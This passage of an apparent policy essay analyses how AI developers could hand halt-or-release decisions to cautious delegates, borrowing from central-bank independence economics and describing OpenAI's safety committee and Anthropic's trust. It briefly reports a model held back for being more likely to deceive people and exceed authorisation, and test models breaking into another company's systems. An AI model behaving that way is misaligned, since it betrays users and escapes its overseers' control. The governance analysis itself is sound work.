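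The opposite argument, for a regulator who cares more about the environment than the government does, concerns keeping promises rather than negotiating them. *Delegation, Commitment, and the Regulatory Mandate* (Besanko and Spulber, 1992) is an early source for it. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) gives the example of a carbon tax. A government promises a high tax so that firms will invest in clean technology, but once they have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices and win votes. Firms expect this and don't invest. The paper proposes a solution adapted from monetary policy.

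In Harstad's model, appointing a greener person can also help a country keep its agreements. A country that breaks its agreement gains immediately, but if the other side finds out, both return to acting alone. In the two-country example, a country that values the next period's payoff at 60% of this period's will keep its word only if the chance of detection is at least 67%. If it hands the decision to someone who finds contributing slightly less painful, with k = −0.25, a 26% chance is enough. This could be valuable for a joint halt by AI developers, who may find it hard to observe what their rivals are training.

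A developer might therefore want a tough negotiator to agree the terms of a joint halt and a cautious delegate to carry it out. If the same cautious person does both, rivals may get her to accept more than the developer's fair share of the burden.

A cautious delegate is not always the best one for keeping a promise. *Delegation and the Ratchet Effect* (Currie, Levine and Rickman, 1999) examines whether regulators should favor industry. A supplier may avoid cutting its costs for fear that the government will respond by paying it less, and a friendly regulator could ease that fear. An AI developer's investors may similarly fear that a strict delegate will keep raising her standards after they have paid for the safeguards she requested. She could reassure them by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy her.

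### What an approval or a halt tells outsiders

People outside the company often see only whether it releases a system, not the evidence behind the decision. They can learn more from the decision if they know who made it. Before anyone decides, the average risk of catastrophe is 10% under the earlier table's assumptions. The next table gives the average risk once outsiders know the decision.

| Decision-maker | After a release | After a halt |
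|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board, no rival | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Weighs harm 3 times as heavily, no rival | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary board, with a rival | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Weighs harm 3 times as heavily, with a rival | 2.5% | 12.5% |

A release by the cautious delegate is much stronger evidence of safety than a release by the board, but her halt is weaker evidence of danger than the board's. Without a rival, she halts more than nine times out of ten, so outsiders hardly change their estimate of the danger when she does.

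A cautious delegate's halt is weaker evidence of danger than the board's, because she would halt at a lower level of risk. This could be a serious problem if the developer hopes that a halt will persuade others to act. Suppose a regulator would restrict the whole industry if it thought the risk was above 12%. If the developer had no rival, a halt by the board would convince the regulator, but a halt by the delegate would not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicts that the evidence about risk will stay ambiguous for a long time. It argues that until the evidence is clearer, most people would see a lone slowdown as a false alarm, although pausing to raise the alarm might sometimes be the best option. A delegate with a reputation for halting at almost anything would make that alarm even less convincing. She could partly solve this by publishing her estimate of the risk and her reasons along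 with her decision.

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The value of biased information* (1985) that a rational decision-maker may do well to consult somebody who already shares their leanings. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this general argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

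Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997) builds on Calvert with a model that allows exact comparisons. Suppose a board values a project at 3 plus an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, which only an adviser can see. A neutral adviser opposes the project when the unknown amount is negative. The amount then averages −5, so the board expects a loss of 2 and drops the project. A strong sceptic opposes the project unless the amount is at least 6. When the sceptic objects, the amount averages −2, so the board still expects to gain 1 and ignores the objection.

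A board that is eager to release would learn most from an equally eager adviser, because a warning from that person would be a surprise. A worried regulator would learn more from a sceptic's approval. The board would often be right, by its own standards, to ignore a cautious delegate's advice, which is one reason to give her a binding decision instead.

Letterie and Swank also consider a project that needs approval from a parliament. Suppose parliament values the project at −4.5 plus the same unknown amount. An adviser who shares the board's preferences approves whenever the unknown amount is above −3. Across approved projects, that amount averages 3.5, which is not enough to persuade parliament. A somewhat more sceptical adviser, who approves only when it is above −1, raises the average to 4.5, which is just enough. The board loses some projects it would have liked but gets the others through.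 An AI developer that needs the trust of regulators or cautious customers may therefore have a selfish reason to appoint someone stricter than its own board.

### What outsiders need to know about the delegate

All of these effects depend on outsiders knowing how cautious the delegate is. Letterie and Swank assume that everybody knows the adviser's bias. If outsiders are unsure, they learn less about the system from each approval, because the delegate may have given it only out of leniency.

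Suppose a rival is about to release a system, and outsiders think the delegate's risk cutoff is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the developer releases its own system, outsiders put the average risk at 6.25%, compared with 2.5% if they had been sure the cutoff was 5%. The release also makes them think the delegate is probably lenient, because a delegate with a 15% cutoff releases three times as often as one with a 5% cutoff.

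Whether she has the final say matters just as much. If outsiders know that her cutoff is 5%, but think there is an even chance that executives would overrule her and apply their own cutoff of 15%, a release again leaves them with an estimate of 6.25%, so a strict delegate who may be overruled reassures them no more than one whose views they don't know.

Rivals also need to know about any private arrangements. Firm B could announce that it has hired an aggressive manager and then secretly promise him a bonus for avoiding a fight. If firm A suspected this, it would enter the market anyway. An AI developer could likewise appoint a famously cautious person but tie her pay to the company's growth or withhold test results from her. Rivals and regulators should therefore want to see her contract and what information she is entitled to, as well as her past statements.

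Developers already publish some of what outsiders would need. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees unredacted reports on the risks from its models, and says that outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, apart from confidential details. Employees and reviewers can use these reports to check whether a release fits the evidence, but not to tell how much risk would make the delegate halt, especially if no decision has yet been close. Outsiders would learn much more from a halt that cost the company a great deal, but they have to decide whether to trust the delegate before they see one.

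## Who holds the halt decision at AI developers

Outsiders need to know who would make the decision to judge whether a developer would keep its promise to halt. At OpenAI, a committee of nonprofit directors can block a release. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors but do not decide on releases themselves. At the other large developers, executives and internal councils have usually made the decision.

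### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. The directors of a public benefit corporation may balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's corporation builds and sells the models, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body. In 2024, after a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, it recommended independent oversight of safety, and that September it took on the role itself. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major model. The committee, along with the full board, can then delay the release until the company has dealt with its concerns. It also helps set the standard it applies,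 because it approves the framework of criteria for launching a model.

In October 2025 these powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with two states. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect the public's interest in charities, agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring on certain conditions. Under the California agreement, the committee stays in the nonprofit, and a contract with the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained matching commitments.

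The committee can act as a cautious delegate because it has the power to halt below the thresholds. Without that power, the company could answer a worried member by pointing out that the model had passed every test. Members can instead use their own judgement when test results are ambiguous or when there is a danger that nobody thought to include in the framework. But the agreement allows the committee to be stricter than the framework without requiring it, so a committee that cleared every model within the thresholds would also comply.

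OpenAI named four members of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026. He helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback and now studies how people could lose control of AI systems.

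Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website published a year after the agreements. Any other member of the committee must therefore also be a company director. When these directors vote on safety, they are allowed to consider only OpenAI's mission, but in most of their other work for the company they must also consider its investors. OpenAI had promised California a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before that deadline.

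### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the original five. As a trustee he voted on who should sit on Anthropic's board, whereas he votes at OpenAI on whether a model is safe enough to release.

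Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. These directors were to become a majority of the board within four years. The company must also notify the Trust before taking certain actions that could greatly change its business. Anthropic expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to more powerful AI, and did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions.

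The Trust is one of the appointers, and the directors are closer to being its delegates. To force a halt that the company's leaders opposed, the trustees would have to remove directors and elect new ones, who would then have to instruct the chief executive or replace him. That could take too long if the release were a week away. The Trust's influence depends much more on choosing, in advance, directors who would be willing to halt, and on those directors knowing they could lose their seats.

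In 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now held a majority, with four of the seven seats. By early October one of those four seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and that the chief executive breaks ties. If the two groups had disagreed about a halt then, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is one of the directors chosen by shareholders, would have made the decision.

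Management holds day-to-day authority. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, left decisions on training and release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They were to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Management probably still decides under the 2026 versions, since Amodei himself explained the delay of November 2026 in an essay. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a body for AI safety, based on the documents Anthropic filed in October for its planned stock market flotation.

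Anthropic's flotation would change the balance of control again. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) described it in mid-November as still to come. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the proposed structure, seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would still elect most of the board. Neither the flotation nor the proposed voting structure would give the trustees a vote on releasing a model.

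### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had safety frameworks in 2025, but none of the frameworks set up a body comparable to OpenAI's committee. Google DeepMind had internal councils review dangerous models. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance or to people they chose, and Meta gave it to a leadership team. xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, which leaves unclear who would stop a release if those employees disagreed.

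In the 2025 versions of these documents, the people who decided whether to halt were employees of the company that would lose money by halting. The companies had not given the decision to anyone outside management, though the people who held it may have been very careful. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

### The committee's record

In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model's release. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

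The committee evidently does more than approve whatever it receives. Requesting data is also an easy way to slow a release, because nobody has to accuse colleagues of building something dangerous. But outsiders do not know which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the members. Holding back a minor model for two weeks would be much weaker evidence of independence than holding back the company's best model for two months while a rival released its own. The company's lack of resistance may mean that it respects the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up anything important.

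#### Astra

The committee faced a harder decision over OpenAI's Astra model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and was pausing some of its work. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did have them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the "critical" rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The company strengthened its safeguards and, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, restricted access to the most advanced hacking features.

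OpenAI released Astra within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It must therefore have approved Astra, or at least chosen not to stop it. Very little is publicly known about what the members examined, whether they disagreed or what conditions they set. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, after the release, so the committee's decision doesn't show how he would vote.

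The members also had little to guide them. OpenAI had intended to update its safety framework before any model reached the critical level, and until then the framework specified no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI gave Astra its rating before making the update. The committee therefore had to judge whether newly designed safeguards were good enough without a standard agreed in advance. When the rules don't cover a case, the decision depends heavily on how cautious the members are, and outsiders had no good way of knowing how cautious these members were.

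#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in completing tasks than earlier models, but also more likely to deceive people and to go beyond what they had authorised.

The public evidence suggests that management made this decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quotes Jain, but not Kolter or any other member of the committee. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part. The committee may still have been involved, for example by asking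 for the tests that the model failed or by telling management privately that it would not approve the release.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, welcomed the delay but wanted a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Knowing who made the decision helps in judging a delegate. If the committee insisted on the delay, it has shown that it can stop a prominent model, but if management acted alone, outsiders learn something about management and almost nothing about the committee.

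A committee with an approval right can add halts but has no need to act when management has already halted. Suppose again that a system's estimated probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and that the committee's halt cutoff is 5%. If competition has pushed management's cutoff up to 15%, the committee will block two thirds of the systems that management wants to release. If management also halts at 5%, it will block none. Two formal requests for delay therefore don't show how strict a committee is, because the number of requests also depends on how careful management is.

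The committee is useful as a safeguard only when management would go ahead. Such cases may be rare while a developer's leaders are publicly calling for a slowdown, as Altman was in September. They would become more common if attitudes changed, but by then outsiders might have seen the committee agree with management for years without learning how it behaves when they disagree.

### Training, internal use and release

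The committee's power over releases is clearer than its power over earlier stages. It oversees the company's safety practices in both developing and deploying models, but the agreement with California mentions halting only in connection with releases. The approval right might also let the committee stop a training run or keep a model from the company's own staff, depending on the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter.

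In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A delegate who sees a model only when it is ready for customers can't prevent harm that occurs during testing. She would need a say in when staff may use a model, which tools they may connect it to and when a training run should stop.

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that the company uses internally and provides for stopping further development when a model reaches the critical level. But it makes the Safety Advisory Group, not the board's committee, responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A second, weaker framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and European Union laws, applies mostly to models that people outside the company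 can use.

OpenAI has halted training work at least twice. It paused some work on Astra in August and restarted its largest training run on August 28. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had further safeguards. Both times the company presented the pause as its own decision.

The table summarises what each body can do, as far as public documents show.

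| Body | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety practices; power to halt unclear | Oversees safety practices; power to halt unclear | Can delay or halt |
| OpenAI's management | Paused work in August and September 2026 | Decides, within the safety framework | Proposes releases and can withhold them |
| Anthropic's Trust | No direct power | No direct power | No direct power; elects most directors |
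| Anthropic's board and management | Decide | Decide | Decide |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (2025 frameworks) | Management | Management | Management or internal councils |

A company barred from releasing a model can still use it to write code and train its successor. The company loses less from such a halt, and management has less reason to resist it, but the dangers that arise inside the company remain and may grow.

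### How cautious these bodies were meant to be

The duty to consider only OpenAI's mission should make the committee more cautious than the company's investors would be, but not more cautious than the nonprofit's directors, who choose the committee and have a duty to the same mission.

OpenAI introduced the committee's original members by their professional positions and did not suggest that it had looked for people more cautious than the rest of the board. Some members may also have outside interests that favour release. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo personally owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. A long halt at OpenAI could hurt such a supplier, although nothing public suggests that the shares have influenced his decisions on the committee.

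Christiano comes closest to the kind of person Rogoff had in mind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to rise. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the steps companies should take if necessary.

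These numbers describe the total risk from AI development, so they can't be compared with a halt cutoff for a single system. Someone who expects a 4% risk over the year might think a particular release adds a hundredth of that risk, or even reduces it by making safety research easier. Christiano said he gave the figures to convey how big he thinks the problem is, and did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before he voted to stop it.

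His worry also seems to rest mainly on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, so better evidence could presumably make him more willing to approve a release. The reasons he gave, which others can check, are that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that companies train their systems to obtain as much reward as possible, which may lead the systems to undermine human control.

It is less clear whether the nonprofit's board wanted someone more cautious than itself. It appointed Christiano, who had publicly criticised the whole industry's preparations, which suggests that it was at least willing to accept such a person. But Christiano wrote that the other directors and the company's leaders took these issues seriously, so the gap between his views and theirs may be small. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the company was mostly concerned about its public image after the summer's incidents.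 Even if the board did want more caution, it added one worried member to an existing committee rather than choosing the whole committee for its caution.

Anthropic asks its Trust to balance shareholders' interests against those of the public, and chose the first trustees partly for their understanding of both the risks and the benefits of AI. The trustees own no shares, so their view of harm may be close to society's, but nobody has asked them or the directors they elect to be more cautious than that. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised one of those directors, Narasimhan, for his experience of getting new technology to people "safely and at scale". He has taken more than 35 medicines through development and approval, so he is probably used to waiting for evidence, but he is also used to judging when there is enough to go ahead.

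The managers who make Anthropic's release decisions would also have to explain a long delay to investors. The Trust can influence who supervises them, but Anthropic has not transferred the halt decision to a more cautious person. OpenAI has gone further by giving an outside committee a veto over releases, though how cautious the committee is depends on whom the nonprofit's board appoints.

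## Whether the appointers can take the decision back

A delegate's veto is worth little if the people who gave it to her can withdraw it when she uses it. Appointers override a delegate when they reverse her decision by giving her instructions, dismissing her or changing the rules she works under. Rogoff's model assumes that overrides are impossible, but somebody at a company can nearly always make one. The value of a cautious delegate therefore depends on how difficult and damaging an override would be for the appointers, and how long it would take.

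### McCallum's objection

The economist Bennett McCallum made the best-known version of this complaint in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), where he argued that a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the motive to break a promise somewhere else.

The argument assumes that the appointers still feel the temptation they chose the delegate to resist, that they keep some means of giving in to it, such as dismissing her, and that nothing stops them from using it. If they had a reliable way to bind themselves, they could have applied it to the original promise and would not have needed a delegate. Outsiders can work this out, so they expect the appointers to give in, just as the appointers would have done without her.

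At an AI developer, the first premise is true of executives and investors who would lose money from a halt, but less clearly true of trustees who own no shares. The second is almost always true. Economists have mostly debated the last premise, that nothing stops the appointers from taking the decision back.

McCallum's paper also weakens his objection. He thought a central bank could decline to create surprise inflation without anything to bind it. If so, a government could also decline to interfere with its bank. He therefore argued only that, if the lack of a binding commitment is a problem for the bank, it is a problem for the bank and the government taken together.

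Nearly a decade earlier, Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, had considered the view that a central bank is a "mere veil", which the government will overrule as soon as the two seriously disagree. He replied that revocable delegation can still help if revoking it takes time. Congress has to hold hearings and debates before it can change the Federal Reserve's charter, and by then the wage contracts may have expired. But he added that legislators wouldn't use their right to stall if they all wanted to reverse the bank's decision. A company's board is much smaller than Congress, its members have more similar interests, and it can meet the same afternoon.

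### Putting a price on going back

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned the objection into a model in which reversing the delegation has a cost. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out its formulas. The government uses Walsh's penalty on inflation, and the order of moves is as follows:

1. The government announces a penalty of tᵃ for each unit of inflation.
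2. Workers and firms form their expectations and sign wage contracts.
3. The government may change the penalty to t, at a cost to itself of ½φ(t − tᵃ)².
4. The central banker chooses inflation.

A higher φ makes changes more expensive. Once wages are settled, the government weighs this cost against the benefit of more inflation, and chooses

t = tᵃ × φ(1 + λ)/[1 + φ(1 + λ)]

The fraction is always less than 1, so the government always weakens the penalty somewhat. Workers and firms expect this. If the government makes the best announcement it can, average inflation is

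λk/[1 + φ(1 + λ)²]

With λ and k both 1, inflation is 1/(1 + 4φ). If changing the penalty costs nothing (φ = 0), inflation is 1, the same as without a delegate, and McCallum is right. If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 1.2, everybody knows it will cut it to 0.8, and inflation is 0.2. If φ is 10, inflation is about 0.02. Inflation reaches zero only if φ is infinite, but a moderate cost removes most of the inflation.

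Jensen's second result is less encouraging, because it shows that a delegate can make low inflation harder to sustain when the government also cares about its reputation. Suppose people who catch the government breaking its word expect high inflation for one period. In the example, a government without a delegate keeps inflation at zero if it values next year at least 50% as much as this year. With a delegate and φ equal to 1, it needs to value next year at least 83% as much. The government now loses something by changing the penalty, which discourages cheating, but the delegate also makes the period after cheating less painful, and this effect is stronger. An AI developer might similarly guard its reputation less carefully if it thought a safety committee would limit the damage from losing it.

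Rotondi disputes this second result. In Jensen's model, only the government has a reputation to protect. Rotondi finds that if the central banker can also build a reputation, delegation can be fully credible when the cost of changing it is high but not prohibitive.

Other economists replied that institutions are harder to change than decisions. Rotondi quotes Alberto Alesina's view that dismissing a conservative central banker is harder than going back on an announcement, and Persson and Tabellini's point that changing the institution only has to be hard for as long as existing contracts last. The change also has to be visible. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff warned that a government could secretly compensate the banker for allowing inflation, which would make the published contract meaningless.

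A delay on overriding a halt probably needs to last longer than the period in which an AI developer would profit from releasing before a rival. If that advantage disappears after two months, a three-month delay removes most of the temptation to override. But appointers who see a difficult halt coming could start the three-month delay before the halt begins. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to halt before the promise had required a halt, so a fixed delay might have postponed that change without preventing it.

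### An override that appointers can buy

If no one could reverse a delegate's decision, society would be stuck with her worst mistakes. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, proposed a compromise in 1992. The government appoints an inflation-averse central banker and keeps the right to override her, but suffers a fixed loss each time it does. After an ordinary economic shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overriding her, so the banker does as she likes. After an extreme shock, she gives way just far enough that the government would gain nothing overall by overriding her. The government therefore gets a better response in a crisis without ever having to override her.

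In the simplified model with λ equal to 1, a banker who sets inflation a distance d from the government's preferred rate imposes an extra loss of d² on the government. If overriding the banker causes the government a loss of c, it will do so whenever d² is greater than c. The banker avoids an override by staying within √c of the government's preferred rate.

Suppose that k is 1, that nine years in ten have no shock, and that the remaining years have a shock of −6 or +6 with equal probability. Suppose also that the banker is the most extreme kind of appointee in Rogoff's model, one who cares only about inflation.

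| Cost of an override | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 13 (never worth paying) | 0 | 1.80 |

When overriding the banker adds 0.3 to the government's loss, the banker keeps inflation at zero in an ordinary year, because the government would like 0.53 but would gain only 0.28 by imposing it. After a shock of −6, the government wants 3.53 and the banker allows 2.98. The expected loss is 0.96, close to the 0.90 under a perfect rule and lower than the 1.12 under Rogoff's best banker. If the penalty for overriding is too small, the banker has to give way in ordinary years too, and people expect inflation. If it is too large, the economy bears the full effect of each crisis. In Lohmann's general model, the best arrangement has a penalty above zero but not high enough to rule out overrides, and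 a banker who is less extreme than this one.

Two countries wrote something similar into law. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 let the government direct the bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to twelve months, by a formal order that it had to publish and put before parliament. The Bank of England Act of 1998 lets the British Treasury, after consulting the governor, issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. In both countries, a government that uses this power mainly risks political damage, because it has to admit publicly that it is overriding the bank.

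British governments did not override the Bank in the first 25 years they had the power to do so. Lohmann's model predicts this, but a simpler possible explanation is that governments and the Bank rarely disagreed badly enough to prompt an override. The lack of overrides is therefore weak evidence about whether the Bank adjusted its decisions to avoid one.

### When competition is the emergency

In Lohmann's model, the government shares society's preferences, so it badly wants to override its central banker only when society badly needs it to. But an AI developer's appointers may be under extreme pressure to override a halt because a rival is about to take the developer's customers. The case for releasing the system may then be no better than before.

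The board in the earlier example counts a benefit of 1 from releasing a system, or 3 if a rival is about to release its own, and a harm of 20 from a catastrophe. Its delegate weighs harm three times as heavily. In this version of the example, overriding the delegate would reduce the board's payoff by 1, through lost trust and resignations.

The board's right to override the delegate produces the wrong result for society in both of these cases. With a rival close behind, the delegate halts a system that has an 8% chance of catastrophe. The board would gain 1.4 by releasing it, more than it loses by overriding her, so it overrides her. Society loses 0.6 if the company alone gains from beating the rival. Without a rival, she halts a system with a 3% chance of catastrophe. The board would gain only 0.4 by releasing it, less than it would lose by overriding her, so it lets the halt stand and society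 misses a benefit of 0.4.

If the board lost more by overriding her, more of her halts would survive pressure. At her cutoff of 5%, the board gains 2 from an override, so any loss above 2 would protect all her halts at this level of competition. But it would also protect her mistakes, including a halt based on a faulty test.

Appointers could instead make the difficulty of an override depend on the reason for it. They might allow one easily if new evidence shows that the system is safer than the delegate thought, but require a long delay and outside approval if only the competition has changed. The stricter procedure should probably also apply to a claim that halting would increase the total risk because a careless rival would take over, since a developer under pressure will find that claim easy to believe. The British requirement of extreme circumstances is a poor model because a company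 could cite the rival's release as the extreme circumstance. Reversing a release in order to halt needs no such protection, and could be allowed without delay or outside approval.

A delegate who expects to be overridden can also give way in part, as Lohmann's banker does. She might approve a release to selected customers, or cut a delay from three months to three weeks. This will sometimes be a sensible compromise, but outsiders would see that the company had never overruled her and might wrongly conclude that she was free to order a halt.

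### Does extra caution make up for weak independence?

Lohmann measures independence by how much the appointers lose if they override the banker. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts instead represent independence as γ, which multiplies the banker's extra weight on inflation, w − 1, so a banker with half the independence needs twice the extra weight to have the same effect.

This assumes that the appointers treat moderate and extreme bankers alike, but they are more likely to overrule someone they disagree with more often. Suppose that γ falls by 1/8 for each extra unit of weight, so that the product is e(1 − e/8), where e is w − 1. The product is 1.5 at an extra weight of 2, peaks at 2 when the extra weight is 4, and falls back to 1.5 at 6. It never reaches the 2.24 that the calm economy needs, and beyond an extra weight of 4, a more cautious appointee produces less cautious policy.

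The trade-off is worse in the AI example. With a rival close behind and an override cost of 1, the board reverses every halt when the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. A delegate who weighs harm 1.5 times as heavily as the board has a cutoff of exactly 10% under this pressure, so she prevents as many dangerous releases as the one who weighs it three times as heavily. When there is no rival, the board overrules neither delegate, so the milder one halts above 3.3% and the stricter one above 1.7%. Under these assumptions, the stricter delegate's extra caution blocks more systems that society would want without preventing any additional dangerous releases.

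A delegate's well-known caution may also make her harder to dismiss, because everyone would understand why she had gone. Appointers who can't make an override harder by formal means might do so by choosing someone like this. But that depends on whether anyone outside would care, and it seems unwise to rely on extreme caution to make up for weak protection.

The appointers with the strongest temptation also don't reliably give up the most control. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts describe a theory by Alex Cukierman, built on Lohmann's model, which predicts that governments give central banks more independence where the temptation to inflate, political instability and government debt are greater. Jakob de Haan and Gert Jan van 't Hag tested these predictions and rejected them. The test was imperfect because their measures of independence partly reflected how strictly the law required stable prices,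 not only how hard the bank was to override.

### How governments remove central bankers

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti built one of the early indexes of central banks' legal independence and also counted how often governors changed. In developing countries, inflation tended to be higher where governors changed more often, but the legal index explained little of it. Argentina changed governors almost once a year between 1950 and 1989. High inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, so the causation probably runs both ways. Low turnover doesn't necessarily indicate independence, because a governor who always does what the government wants may stay for decades.

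Turkey provides a clearer case. In March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, for raising the main interest rate from 17% to 19% two days earlier. Erdoğan had appointed him less than five months before. The lira fell sharply when markets reopened after the dismissal.

In the United States, a president has found removal much harder. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 a federal housing official publicly accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Federal Reserve. She denies it. Five days later President Donald Trump announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Cook sued, arguing that he wanted to force the bank to cut interest rates.

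In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four on 29 June that Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while the case continued. It held that courts can review the president's reasons and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. A president must also give a governor some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) notes that Trump had published his dismissal letter on social media without sending it to her directly.

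The majority was also concerned about the effect on governors who keep their jobs. If any alleged misstep, however old, could justify a dismissal, governors would take that into account when voting. The threat would then influence policy even if no one were dismissed, much as the government's unused power does in Lohmann's model.

The ruling did not settle whether Trump had cause, and it left him free to try again with proper notice. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for senior posts. On 6 November both sides asked a judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in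 White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The administration has set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

Whatever happens next, Cook kept her vote for more than a year after the president tried to take it away. Most AI developers could expect to lead a rival for far less time than that. Cook was protected by a fixed term, a legal test for removal and a court that the president did not control. Removing her would also have changed only one of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates.

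The protection depended on the court as much as on the statute. Fortune (2026) reported that on the same day, the justices upheld Trump's firings of the heads of other independent agencies, even though federal laws required cause for those dismissals too. Like the people who had relied on those laws, an AI developer's delegate could find that she has much less protection than she thought if nobody had tested her contract before the company wanted to break it.

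### OpenAI's reversal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal authority to do this. The nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had no right to replace its board.

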